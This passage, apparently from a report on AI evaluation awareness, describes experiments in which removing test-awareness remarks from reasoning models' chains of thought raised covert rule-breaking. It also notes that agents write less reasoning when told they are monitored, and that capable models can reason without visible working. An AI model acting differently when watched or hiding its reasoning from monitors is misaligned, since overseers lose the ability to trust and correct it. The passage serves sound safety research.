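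A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently as a result, so experiments that alter its belief give more direct evidence. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chains of thought of OpenAI reasoning models. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. OpenAI has since found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

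In a game, a model that suspects it is being tested might cooperate because it guesses that the researchers want kindness, or defect because it guesses that they want the textbook answer. Opus 4.6's good record with Affonso and bad record on the server could mean that it behaves better in obvious tests, but they could equally mean that it copes badly with conflicts that nobody has explained to it. Presenting the same conflict both as a payoff table and as a job would help to distinguish these explanations.

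As models improve, reading the chain of thought will become a less reliable way to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested. In the tests reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Guessing that a prisoner's dilemma is a test takes much less work, so a model could do it without writing anything down.
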